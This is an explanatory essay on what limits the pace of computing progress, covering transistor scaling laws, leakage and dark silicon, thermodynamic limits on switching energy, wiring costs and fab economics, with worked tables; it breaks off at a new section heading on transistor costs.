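# What limits the pace of computing progress: physics, investment and expectations

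## What computing progress measures, and what it means to limit it

Computers have been getting faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient for about eighty years. For most of that time the growth has been roughly exponential, with a similar percentage improvement each year. Intel's 4004 of 1971, the first processor on a single chip, had about 2,300 transistors (the switches that do a chip's computing) and carried out 92,000 instructions a second, according to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (González, 2018). By 2016, Nvidia was selling a graphics processor, the GP100, with 15 billion transistors.

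People disagree about whether computers would have improved faster or more slowly if people had spent their money differently. Some engineers think that physics and the difficulty of the work set the pace, so extra money would have made little difference. Others think the pace followed what customers would pay for. Still others think the industry improved at the rate it did largely because everyone in it expected that rate and planned for it. To judge between these views, we need to know what "improved" means, because computing has several measures of progress, and they have changed at different rates.

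### Five measures of progress

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the 45 years between the 4004 and the GP100, that number doubled 22 to 23 times, almost exactly the rate in the law. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, the source of the GP100 figure, shows transistor counts still following the exponential trend in 2018.

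The speed of a single processor rose with transistor counts for a while and then stalled. Clock frequency is the number of steps a processor takes per second. The 4004 ran at 740,000 steps a second. IBM's POWER6, which the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) treated as a possible exception to the general stall, ran at 4.7 billion, more than six thousand times as many. Frequencies stalled because higher ones need more power, and Dennard scaling, the rule that shrinking transistors and their voltage together keeps power per unit of chip area constant, had broken down. Designers used the additional transistors to put more cores, or processors, on each chip. Rupp noted that by 2018, programs written for one core were speeding up mainly because compilers, the software that translates programs for the machine, could spread the work across several cores.

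Energy per operation has fallen further than almost any other quantity in engineering. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that it fell from about 100 joules in the 1940s to picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in modern AI chips. The 4004 falls in between, at about five millionths of a joule per instruction (half a watt divided by 92,000 instructions a second). Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, reports that the computing done per unit of energy doubled every 1.6 years from the start of the computer age, but only every 2.6 years after 2000. Over ten years, the older rate gives a 76-fold gain and the newer one 14-fold.

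Those figures are for machines running at full load, which most computers rarely do. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD found that between 2008 and 2016 efficiency improved faster in typical use, which includes long idle stretches, than at full load. Supercomputers do run at full load, and *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that from 2008 to 2023 their efficiency doubled every 2.29 years and their performance every 1.85 years. A machine that kept to both trends would have drawn about three times as much power in 2023 as in 2008.

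Price-performance is the number of computing operations per second that a dollar buys. For AI chips, the research group Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the total peak performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Nvidia's GB300, which began shipping in volume in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Peak performance comes from a specification sheet, and real programs often fall well short of it. Prices also include the seller's profit margin, so price-performance can rise or fall with competition even when the technology doesn't change.

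Total compute is all the computing power that people buy or have in use. It can grow without technical progress if people buy more machines. The amount bought and the amount in use can grow at slightly different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while newly installed power was 2.7 times that of 2024.

Someone who measures progress by clock frequency will say it ended years ago, while someone who measures it by total compute will see no sign of it ending, and the two can still agree on every fact. People who argue about what limits "computing progress" are often using different measures.

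### Moore's cost curve

The paper behind Moore's law is mostly about cost, although the law is usually presented as a story about technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian firm that made integrated circuits, in which several electronic components share one piece of silicon. These circuits cost more than hand-wired ones, and NASA and the US military were almost the only buyers, as the lithography specialist Chris Mack recounts in *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015). In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore argued that integrated circuits would become the cheaper option.

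A simple chip costs about the same to make and package whether it holds five components or ten, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. But silicon has defects, and one defect in the wrong place can ruin a chip. The more components a maker puts on each chip, the more chips fail, and the working chips must be priced to cover the failed ones. Past some point this loss outweighs the saving. Plotted against the number of components, the cost per component is therefore a U-shaped curve, and the most economical chip to build is the one at its minimum.

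A simple example with invented numbers shows how the minimum cost per component moves. Suppose every chip costs $5 to make, however many components it holds, and the share of chips that work falls exponentially as components are added. In the "early" process, 37% of chips with 50 components work. In the "later" process, engineers have halved the risk of failure per component, so the share doesn't fall to 37% until chips have 100 components.

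| Components on the chip | Cost per working component, early process | Cost per working component, later process |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.61 | $0.55 |
| 50 | $0.27 | $0.16 |
| 100 | $0.37 | $0.14 |
| 200 | $1.36 | $0.18 |

With the better process, the design with the lowest cost per component has 100 components instead of 50, and that cost halves. The process makes little difference for small chips. Engineers can lower the risk of a defect in each component by making manufacturing cleaner or the components smaller. Smaller components help because defects land at random, so the risk depends mostly on area.

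Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest for chips with 50 components. That number had been roughly doubling each year, and he expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. He calculated that 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch with the precision manufacturers already had. He thought it was harder to say when such a chip would pay than whether anyone could build it.

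By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel, which was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, within a factor of two of the forecast. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) divides the growth in components per chip among three causes. The most complex device of 1959 was a single transistor, and sixteen annual doublings implied a 65,000-fold increase by 1975. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called circuit and device cleverness, mainly wasting less of the chip's surface on gaps, insulation and wiring.

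Clever layout can increase density only until a chip has no wasted space left. Moore thought that the charge-coupled devices, memory chips Intel was then developing, were close to the densest practical layout and allowed at most another fourfold improvement. Larger chips and narrower lines had provided a little over nine of the sixteen doublings, or about one every 1.7 years. Moore revised his forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

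The forecast proved more accurate than the reasoning behind it. Intel gave up on charge-coupled memories because they made too many errors, yet processors have doubled their transistor counts roughly every two years since the early 1970s, according to Mack's IEEE Spectrum article. Memory chips, which are simpler to design, doubled theirs about every 18 months.

Rock's law, which is less famous than Moore's, is the observation that the cost of a new fab, a factory that makes chips, doubles about every four years. Moore credited it to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025). An advanced fab now costs more than $10 billion. Moore's law can more than offset the rising cost, because each chip gets four times as many transistors over the same four years. If the fab makes as many chips as before, its cost per transistor halves. But someone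 has to pay for the whole fab before it sells its first chip, and earning that money back takes a very large market.

### Spending and price-performance

For the computing power that people buy in a given year, there is a simple identity:

total compute = spending × price-performance

The computing power bought each year is spending multiplied by price-performance, since dollars times operations per second per dollar gives operations per second. Their yearly growth factors therefore multiply too. In a hypothetical case where spending triples every year and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4, the computing power bought grows by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year.

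Spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale, which divides the growth fairly because logarithms turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of 3, the factor for spending, is 1.10, and that of 1.4, the factor for price-performance, is 0.34, for a total of 1.44. After five years at these rates, buyers get about 1,300 times as much compute. They would get 5.4 times as much if spending stayed flat, and 243 times as much if price-performance stayed flat.

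This accounting does not show what causes what, because the two factors affect each other. Cheaper computing can bring in new customers and so raise spending. A surge in orders can let sellers charge more, which lowers price-performance, but the profits can also fund research for the next generation of chips. In the example, buyers might not have tripled their spending without the better chips, so technology may deserve more than a quarter of the credit.

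The identity does show that "spending differently" has two meanings. A buyer with more money can get more machines almost at once, as long as factories can supply them. A government or chipmaker that spends more on research and new fabs is trying to raise price-performance, and has to wait years to find out whether it worked. Evidence that buying more machines speeds up computing progress therefore doesn't show whether spending more on research and fabs does too.

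### Four kinds of limit

People who say that something limits computing may have very different things in mind.

More spending cannot raise a limit set by physical law. Moore named two such limits in 1975: the charge on the electron and the atomic structure of matter. The second means, for example, that a wire cannot be thinner than an atom. Such limits apply to a particular way of building computers, however, and a different device may have different ones.

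An unsolved engineering problem is something that physics allows but nobody yet knows how to do reliably. For many years the standard example was extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print finer patterns on chips. The industry had expected it as early as 2004. According to Mack's IEEE Spectrum article, chipmakers were still waiting for it in 2015 and were printing some layers in two passes with the older light, which took twice as long.

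Cost can also limit progress, when engineers know how to make an improvement but it would not earn back the expense. Moore's papers often describe this limit. In 1965, Moore wrote that nothing fundamental kept the share of working chips below 100% and that "only the engineering effort is needed". Ten years later, he expected defects to keep falling for as long as the reduction had "sufficient economic merit to justify the effort".

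The last kind of limit is a plan that nobody tries to beat. If every chipmaker, toolmaker and customer expects a doubling in two years, a firm that could manage it in eighteen months might not try, because its suppliers' tools might not be ready and its customers might have no products to put the chips in. Mack calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, a forecast that comes true because people act on it, but in that account firms act mostly from fear of falling behind competitors, which makes them hurry. The same forecast could also hold back firms that are able to move faster, though this effect is harder to detect because a project that nobody started leaves no record of failure.

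Real cases mix these kinds of limits. Clock frequency stalled because of heat and power, a limit that was both physical and economic. The National Academies report described the power of modern processors as having reached a level that made further increases questionable "from an economic perspective". Faster clocks were possible, but customers were unwilling to pay for the electricity and cooling they required.

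A label therefore settles little, and it is more useful to ask what would change if a supposed limit alone were loosened. If progress would speed up, the limit is a binding constraint. A limit can also be real without setting the pace today, in which case loosening it would change little.

We can apply this test to two examples from Moore's papers. In 1975, the lines on the best chips were 5 micrometres wide, and Moore foresaw no basic problem until about 1 micrometre, so smaller atoms would have made no difference to that year's chips. In 1965, defects were a binding limit for some circuits but not for others made in the same factories. Packaging the ordinary small circuits then on sale cost so much more than the silicon that, as Moore pointed out, makers had no incentive to improve their yields. Fewer defects would have changed little for those products, but they would have turned a circuit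 with 1,000 components from a curiosity into something worth selling.

The test can mislead when two limits bind at once. If a fab learns to print twice as many transistors on a chip that can shed only enough heat to run the current number, the better printing alone gains nothing. Better cooling alone would also gain nothing if there were no more transistors to cool. The answer then has to include both limits. It also has to specify a period, because loosening one limit allows progress only until it reaches the next, which may be a few months or a decade away.

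## The case that physics sets the pace

On one view, computers have improved about as fast as physics allowed. Chipmakers always had reason to hurry because faster chips won customers, so progress slowed only when the next step was too hard.

People who hold this view often compare computers with cars. Carmakers have had huge markets and research budgets for a century, yet cars don't halve in price every two years. A car has to be large enough to carry people, but a computer only has to move bits, which can be tiny. On a modern chip, a bit is a few hundred electrons on one transistor. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, recalls that the physicist Richard Feynman said in 1959 that there was "plenty of room at the bottom", but thinks relatively little of that room is left.

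The comparison explains why computers could keep improving for so long, but not how fast they improved, because the same room for shrinking would have allowed a doubling every year or every four years. To explain the rate by physics, we need cases in which engineers tried to go faster and failed. The best-documented case is the end of Dennard scaling.

### How Dennard scaling worked

Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published their scaling rule in 1974. Suppose a new process generation shrinks every transistor's length and width to about 0.71 (1/√2) of their previous values. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip. It also switches in 0.71 of the time, so the clock can run about 40% faster. Engineers lower the voltage by the same factor, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant.

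The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The capacitance falls to 0.71 of its old value, the square of the voltage falls to 0.5, and the frequency rises to 1.41. The product is 0.5, so each transistor uses half as much power, and a chip with twice as many transistors uses the same total power as before.

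The saving depends heavily on the voltage. The table gives the change over one generation when the voltage falls and when it doesn't.

| | Voltage falls, clock speeds up | Voltage fixed, clock speeds up | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.41 | × 1.41 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.71 |
| Power per chip | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.41 |

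If voltage stayed fixed and chips kept getting faster at the old rate, their power consumption would double every generation. Even if they got no faster, power consumption would rise by 41% each generation.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. The supply voltage has to exceed that threshold by a good margin, or the transistor switches slowly and unreliably, so engineers who lower the supply must eventually lower the threshold too. But heat gives electrons random energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier in a transistor that is supposed to be off. At room temperature, this leakage grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts taken off the threshold, even in an ideal conventional transistor. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 volts would multiply the leakage by 100,000.

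Dennard's theory left out leakage, which was reasonable in 1974. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that in CMOS, the standard design of silicon logic, leakage power was about 0.01% of switching power when the smallest features were 1 micrometre wide, and roughly 10% at 100 nanometres. The insulating layer under the gate was also becoming too thin to shrink further. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* dates the end of Dennard scaling to the 90-nanometre generation, which reached the market in the mid-2000s.

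*The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon* (;login:, 2012) reports that transistor counts had risen tenfold in a decade while supply voltage had fallen only 30%. On chips of constant size, Dennard's rule would have required a fall of 68%. Since energy depends on the square of the voltage, each switch was using about five times as much energy as it would have under the rule.

Clock speeds stalled almost at once. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because, as Markov writes, its power density needed awkward cooling. Other makers also kept clock speeds between 1 and 6 gigahertz and turned to multiple cores. The average clock frequency in records of the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of test programs, barely changed after the 2006 edition, according to *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (2024).

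This episode is hard to explain without physics. Rival firms had every reason to beat each other, yet their clock speeds stalled in the same range within a few years, although the industry had forecast much faster clocks. With more money, firms could have bought more elaborate cooling, but they couldn't have changed how leakage depends on temperature.

Dennard's arithmetic also roughly accounts for the slowdown in Koomey's law, the trend in energy efficiency whose doubling time lengthened from 1.6 to 2.6 years after 2000. The energy of one switch is proportional to C × V². Under Dennard scaling, it falls by 65% each generation, so with a new generation every two years, efficiency doubles every 1.3 years. If the voltage is fixed, only the capacitance falls, and efficiency doubles every four years. Both measured doubling times lie between 1.3 and four years. Efficiency has improved faster than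 it would have at a fixed voltage, presumably because voltage still fell slightly and designers found other ways to save energy.

### Dark silicon

If a chip gets twice as many transistors but hardly any more power, some of them have to stay off. Engineers call that part of the chip "dark silicon". In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) set out to calculate how large that part would become, and whether adding cores could replace the lost gains in clock speed.

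They combined three models. The first projected the speed, size and power of transistors over five generations, from 45 to 8 nanometres. It had an optimistic version from the ITRS, the industry's technology roadmap, and a more conservative one from the engineer Shekhar Borkar. For the second, they collected data on 152 real processors and used 20 of them, all made at 45 nanometres, to work out the least power and area a single core needs to reach a given speed. The third assembled cores into whole chips, some with a few powerful cores like an ordinary processor, others with many simple ones like a graphics processor (GPU). For each of 12 highly parallel test programs, they then searched for the best chip that fitted within 111 square millimetres and 125 watts.

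Five doublings of performance would have made chips 32 times as fast. With the roadmap's transistors, the best chips would have been 7.9 times as fast on average after ten years, a gain of 23% a year. Under the conservative transistor assumptions, they would have been 3.7 times as fast, a gain of 14% a year. The team's "nearly 24-fold gap" is the difference between 32 and 7.9; their ratio is about four. Even with the roadmap's transistors, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8.

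Power was only part of the reason. When the team gave the 8-nanometre chips practically unlimited power, eight of the 12 programs still ran no more than ten times as fast, because parts of them had to run one step after another. When the team instead kept the power limit and made the programs 99% parallel, most sped up only about 15-fold. Both power and the programs' sequential parts limited the speedup, but only the power limit came from transistor physics.

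In MIRI's 2013 interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, Esmaeilzadeh said that some people in industry and academia found the conclusions too pessimistic, but that early measurements suggested they were too optimistic. The pessimism was justified for the clock speeds of ordinary processors. The roadmap version assumed that transistors would allow clocks almost four times as fast by the 8-nanometre generation, but actual speeds rose far less.

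GPUs did much better than the forecast. *KHARMA* (2024), a paper on astrophysical simulation software, puts the growth of their arithmetic performance from 2006 to 2023 at 2^(0.49t), with t in years. That is a factor of 30 per decade, close to the factor of 32 that the dark silicon team thought unachievable.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the forecast covered whole programs on a chip of fixed size and power. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, measures 814 square millimetres and draws up to 700 watts, so part of the growth came from bigger chips that use more power. GPUs also run work that divides easily among thousands of cores, such as the matrix multiplications used in AI, so the second of the two limits doesn't apply.

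Designers also found a use for transistors that can't all run at once, by filling part of a chip with specialised circuits, for video or encryption for example, and switching each one on only when a program needs it. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) credits this approach with keeping performance growing despite dark silicon, and notes that it is worthwhile only because transistors became so cheap. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (2023) argues that phone makers can tolerate idle silicon because the screen, camera and memory cost more than the processor, but that the approach suits supercomputers less well because processors account for over half the purchase price.

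The forecast was therefore right about the transistors but underestimated what designers could do with them. Esmaeilzadeh expected the damage to come through economics, because chipmakers might stop paying to develop new generations of transistors if they couldn't use them.

### The least energy a switch can use

Leakage made it hard to lower the energy of a switch, but it doesn't show how low that energy could go. Physics sets a minimum energy for any machine that discards information, and ordinary logic gates constantly discard it. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) points out that when an AND gate outputs 0, nobody can tell from the output which of three pairs of inputs produced it.

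In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) gives this minimum heat, called the Landauer limit, as 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, about room temperature. Cooling the chip doesn't reduce the total energy needed, because a refrigerator uses at least as much energy to move the heat into a room-temperature environment as the cooling saves.

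A switch that used so little energy would be useless, because thermal noise would keep flipping it. If an energy barrier E separates 0 from 1, the chance that heat flips the switch is about e^(−E/kT). To keep the chance of an error to p, the barrier must be at least kT ln(1/p), and a switch that works in the straightforward way loses that much energy each time it switches, according to *Power dissipation in spintronic devices*.

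p has to be very small in a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 4.6 × 10²⁶ switches a year. Keeping errors to one a year requires a barrier of kT ln(4.6 × 10²⁶), or 61 kT, which is about 90 times the Landauer limit.

Published estimates are similar or somewhat higher. *Comments on "sub-KBT micro-electromechanical irreversible logic gate"* (2016) gives 70 to 100 kT for today's processors, and *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012) gives about 2kT ln(1/p) for a practical switch, which would double the 61 kT figure. Because the barrier depends on the logarithm of the error rate, tolerating a million times as many errors lowers it by only 14 kT. Only programs that tolerate very frequent errors could save more. A neural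 network that could tolerate one error per thousand switching operations would need just 7 kT.

Real transistors still use far more energy than any of these figures. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that one of the best current transistors uses 30 to 50 attojoules per switch (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules). They estimate that the minimum for reliable logic is about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules, roughly a hundredth of what that transistor uses.

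Markov distinguishes loose limits, which are too far from current practice to restrict anyone, from tight ones, which are close to what engineers achieve. Two calculations from basic physics put the end of Moore's law 150 and 600 years away, and Markov dismisses both as too loose to matter. The Landauer limit is also loose for today's chips. The thermal noise floor is tighter, though the hundredfold gap between it and them still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

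### From one switch to one multiplication

According to its data sheet, the H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers at 700 watts. That works out to 0.71 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a million attojoules), about 250 million times the Landauer limit. Each operation takes a great many switches, so this ratio overstates how wasteful the chip is.

Multiplying two 4-bit numbers by the school method means multiplying each bit of one by each bit of the other, which takes 16 AND gates, and then adding the results. Ho and colleagues count 368 transistors in the full circuit and think a good designer could reduce this to 300. The transistor count grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. A real chip also needs transistors to fetch instructions, store intermediate results and synchronize its operations. The H100 has about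 148,000 transistors for each operation it completes per clock cycle.

If a tenth of those switch each time, an operation takes about 15,000 switches at 48 attojoules each. The 48 attojoules agree with the estimate by Mamaluy and colleagues about as well as such rough figures can, given that they also cover wiring. The 250-million-fold gap is then the product of 15,000 switches per operation and an energy per switch about 17,000 times the Landauer limit. The need for reliability explains a factor of about 90 in that 17,000. Better transistors and wires could reduce the remaining factor of almost 200, while simpler circuits would reduce the number of switches.

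### Wires and the cost of moving data

Smaller transistors use less energy, but thinner wires don't use less for the same length. Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of on-chip wiring stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. At 0.7 volts, charging a centimetre of wire stores about half a picojoule, most of what the H100 uses for an entire 16-bit operation. Most estimates attribute about half of a chip's energy use to its wiring.

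Thin wires are also slow. A smaller cross-section has more resistance, and a taller or wider wire has more capacitance with its neighbours. Since the delay depends on resistance times capacitance, a wire can be fast or densely packed but not both, as Markov puts it. Chipmakers responded by stacking wires in more layers, going from four of equal thickness in 2000 to as many as 16 of varying thickness a decade later. They also add repeaters, gates that only boost a passing signal. By 2014 these made up 50 to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips.

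Fetching data from outside the chip takes even more energy. Ho and colleagues put a read from main memory at about 5 picojoules per bit, so fetching one 16-bit number takes 80 picojoules, over a hundred times the energy the H100 uses to do arithmetic on it. Chips that are good at AI work therefore use each number many times before fetching the next. When a program can't do that, the processor sits idle until data arrives, and a faster processor wouldn't speed up the program.

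Signals have a top speed, which limits communication in a way that depends very little on technology. In t steps, a processor on a flat chip can receive data only from an area proportional to t², and the hardware in that area can perform at most about t³ operations in that time. A job of 10¹² operations therefore needs at least around 10⁴ steps, however many processors work on it. In a three-dimensional machine, the limit is about t⁴ operations, so the same job needs at least around 10³ steps. Markov attributes the argument to a 1988 paper by David Fisher and considers the limit one of the few reasonably tight ones in computing, because many parallel programs already spend their time waiting for data.

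### Atoms and light

The thinnest part of a transistor is the insulating layer under its gate. Markov puts it at 0.5 nanometres in the 22-nanometre generation, which is only a few atoms. At that thickness, a few missing atoms can change how a transistor behaves, no two transistors are quite alike, and current leaks through the layer.

Other dimensions are much further from the size of an atom. The names of process generations no longer describe physical dimensions. In a "3 nm" process, neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart. Ho and colleagues report that the IRDS, the successor to the ITRS roadmap, projected in 2022 that this spacing would shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank in proportion in both directions, 1.6 times as many would fit on a flat chip, whereas Moore's law would require about 180 times as many over those 15 years. Unless chipmakers stack transistors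 in many layers, the law will fail on this measure well before transistors approach the size of an atom.

Lithography has its own limit, because a lens can't focus light to an arbitrarily small spot. With light of 193 nanometres and the best lenses, the textbook formula gives a smallest feature of about 69 nanometres. Chipmakers still used that light for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations, and then for 14. They printed some layers in more than one pass, lit the mask from chosen angles, and distorted its pattern so that the blurred image came out in the right shape.

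### How much efficiency is left

Ho and colleagues combined these costs into an estimate of the best efficiency that ordinary digital chips could ever reach. The energy of one operation is the sum of a term for transistors and a term for wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × length of a wire × number of wires × V²)

Nobody knows the ultimate value of any of these quantities, so the team gave each a range.

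| Quantity, for one 4-bit operation | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J (7 kT) | 10⁻¹⁸ J (240 kT) |
| Number of switches, and of wires charged | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

They drew random values from the ranges many times and calculated the efficiency each time. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Converted to 16-bit operations, that is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. If efficiency keeps improving at the rate of Koomey's law since 2000, chips would reach that level in 20 years, by the early 2040s. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so it could take between 14 and 26 years.

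The widest range in the table is the number of switches, which depends more on circuit design than on physics. Voltage matters almost as much because its effect is squared. A transistor can in theory work at 36 millivolts, but circuits at very low voltage run so slowly that they leak current for longer during each operation. In several test circuits, energy use was lowest at about 0.2 volts. Slower circuits also require buying more chips to do the same work, so how much of the factor of 200 is usable depends partly on what silicon costs.

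*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* places the floor much higher, at about 100 femtojoules (0.1 picojoules) per operation. That would leave room for a sevenfold improvement on the H100's efficiency, or about seven years of progress. The paper cites Ho and colleagues as one of its two sources for this floor, but their central estimate for a 16-bit operation is 3.4 femtojoules. Their figure deserves more weight because they show how they derived it.

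Both estimates apply only to ordinary digital chips that turn the energy of each switch into heat. Analog circuits that multiply by adding up electric charge might need only a handful of charge transfers where digital logic needs thousands of switches. Mamaluy and colleagues think such circuits could use 100 to 10,000 times less energy than today's systems, though engineers would have to redesign the transistors. Reversible computing, which erases no information, could in principle go below the Landauer limit.

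### Earlier limits that gave way

An obvious objection is that engineers have overcome predicted limits before. Better masks took lithography past its 69-nanometre limit, and Markov remarks of lithography that "some limits are formulated to be broken". In the early 2000s the ITRS projected that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then adopted FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a thin upright fin of silicon, and a 2014 measurement put leakage below 2% of a processor's energy use. In 1995 an Intel researcher called wiring the real limit on fast chips, but chips kept improving for decades with more layers of wiring.

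Each of these limits held only for a particular method, such as using a flat transistor or a mask that matches the pattern to be printed, and engineers got past it by changing the method. The 60-millivolt rule for leakage also holds only for transistors in which electrons climb over a barrier, and researchers have built others in which electrons tunnel through it. But those devices haven't replaced ordinary transistors, and in the two decades since Dennard scaling ended, nobody has found a way to make voltage fall at its old rate.

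Thermal noise, the speed of light and the size of atoms set limits that no choice of material or shape can remove. A machine that stores bits in magnets, for example, must protect them from heat just as one that uses electric charge must. But chips are still far from the limits set by noise and atomic size, since a switch uses about a hundred times the energy that reliability requires and transistors sit tens of nanometres apart. Only the speed of signals already slows many programs. Voltage and wiring, the obstacles that have slowed chips most since 2005, are more like those that engineers have overcome before, though they have lasted longer than most.

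## The case that costs and markets set the pace

The chip industry has largely paid for its own progress. Better chips attract new customers, sales to those customers pay for research and new fabs, and the new fabs make better chips. On this view, physics determines how hard the next step is, but a company takes that step only if it expects to recover its investment. When no company expects to, progress slows, even if engineers know how to continue.

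Robert Colwell, a former Intel chip designer who then ran an electronics office at DARPA, the US military's research agency, made this case to chip engineers in 2013. Scientific American's *End of Moore's Law* gives the reasoning. Intel spent billions on each process generation because it expected to earn back even more. If it doubted those profits, it might not invest, and the toolmakers would then stop developing the machines that every other chipmaker needed too. One company's budget decision could therefore end Moore's law even if physics still allowed it to continue.

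Colwell expected Moore's law to end at 7 nanometres in 2020, or at 5 nanometres in 2022 if the industry made one last effort. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced chips, went on to make chips at 3 nanometres and, in late 2025, at 2 nanometres.

Esmaeilzadeh's warning about dark silicon rests on the same logic, since customers won't pay for transistors that a chip can't power.

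### What a leading-edge fab costs

When Colwell spoke, the foundry GlobalFoundries had built a $6 billion plant in New York State, and a research building was about to raise the total cost to $8 billion. A few years later, according to Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law*, the most advanced fabs cost more than $10 billion and single machines cost nearly $100 million. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) puts the cost of a fab at $15–20 billion.

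These plants differ in size, so comparing the cost of a fixed capacity is fairer. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates that the capacity to process 50,000 wafers a month (the silicon discs on which fabs make many chips at once) required about $16 billion of capital for N5, the process TSMC introduced in 2020, and requires $28–30 billion for N2, the 2-nanometre process. One reason for the increase is that fabs can reuse less of their old equipment. They kept 60 to 70% of it at the last major transition, but the newest processes change the shape of the transistor and move the power wiring to the back of the chip, which makes many existing machines obsolete.

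An increase from $16 billion to $29 billion in five and a half years is a doubling every six or seven years, slower than the four years of Rock's law. This is mainly because new generations now come further apart. With a new generation every two years, Rock's law implies that cost doubles over two generations, and it nearly doubled over the two generations from N5 to N2.

Predictions that rising costs would halt progress have been no more accurate than predictions of physical barriers. *Why Quantum Information Processing* (2003) assumed that fab costs doubled with every chip generation and projected that a fab would cost about $40 billion in 2010. According to Evertiq's *Is Moore's Law becoming academic?* (2009), the research firm iSuppli forecast that year that manufacturing tools for chips below about 20 nanometres would cost too much to pay off through volume production. Intel was selling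 14-nanometre chips five years later.

### How a fab earns its money back

Suppose a foundry spends $29 billion on a fab that can process 600,000 wafers a year, and wants to recover the money in five years. Foundries rarely publish the cost of developing a single process, so assume it is $10 billion. For comparison, Intel (2026) reported spending $3.4 billion on research and development in one quarter, including chip design. Assume also that materials, power and wages cost $5,000 a wafer, and that customers pay $20,000 a wafer.

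| | Wafers sold in five years | Fab cost per wafer | Development cost per wafer | Running cost per wafer | Total per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fab, full | 3.0 million | $9,667 | $3,333 | $5,000 | $18,000 |
| One fab, 60% full | 1.8 million | $16,111 | $5,556 | $5,000 | $26,667 |
| Two fabs, full | 6.0 million | $9,667 | $1,667 | $5,000 | $16,333 |

Each wafer contributes $15,000 towards $39 billion of fixed costs, so the foundry breaks even at 2.6 million wafers, or 87% of the fab's capacity. The real break-even point is higher, because investors want a return. If they require 10% a year on the fab, the fab's cost per wafer rises to about $12,750, and the foundry loses money even at full capacity.

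After five years the foundry has paid for the plant, and each additional wafer costs it only $5,000. Old fabs can therefore sell cheaply for a long time, and a new process must offer customers enough to make them switch. Markov expects that near the end of Moore's law, only chips with broad markets, such as processors, GPUs and memory, will justify the most advanced processes, while makers of specialised circuits will stay with older ones.

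The two-fab row shows the advantage of size. Both fabs use the same process, so a foundry with twice the customers pays half as much per wafer for development. Smaller rivals fall behind on cost and eventually give up. Around 2017 Soft Machines counted four companies at the leading edge: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. By July 2025 there were three (Smith and Cutress, 2025, *Intel 2025 Q2 Financials*).

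### When transistors stopped getting cheaper

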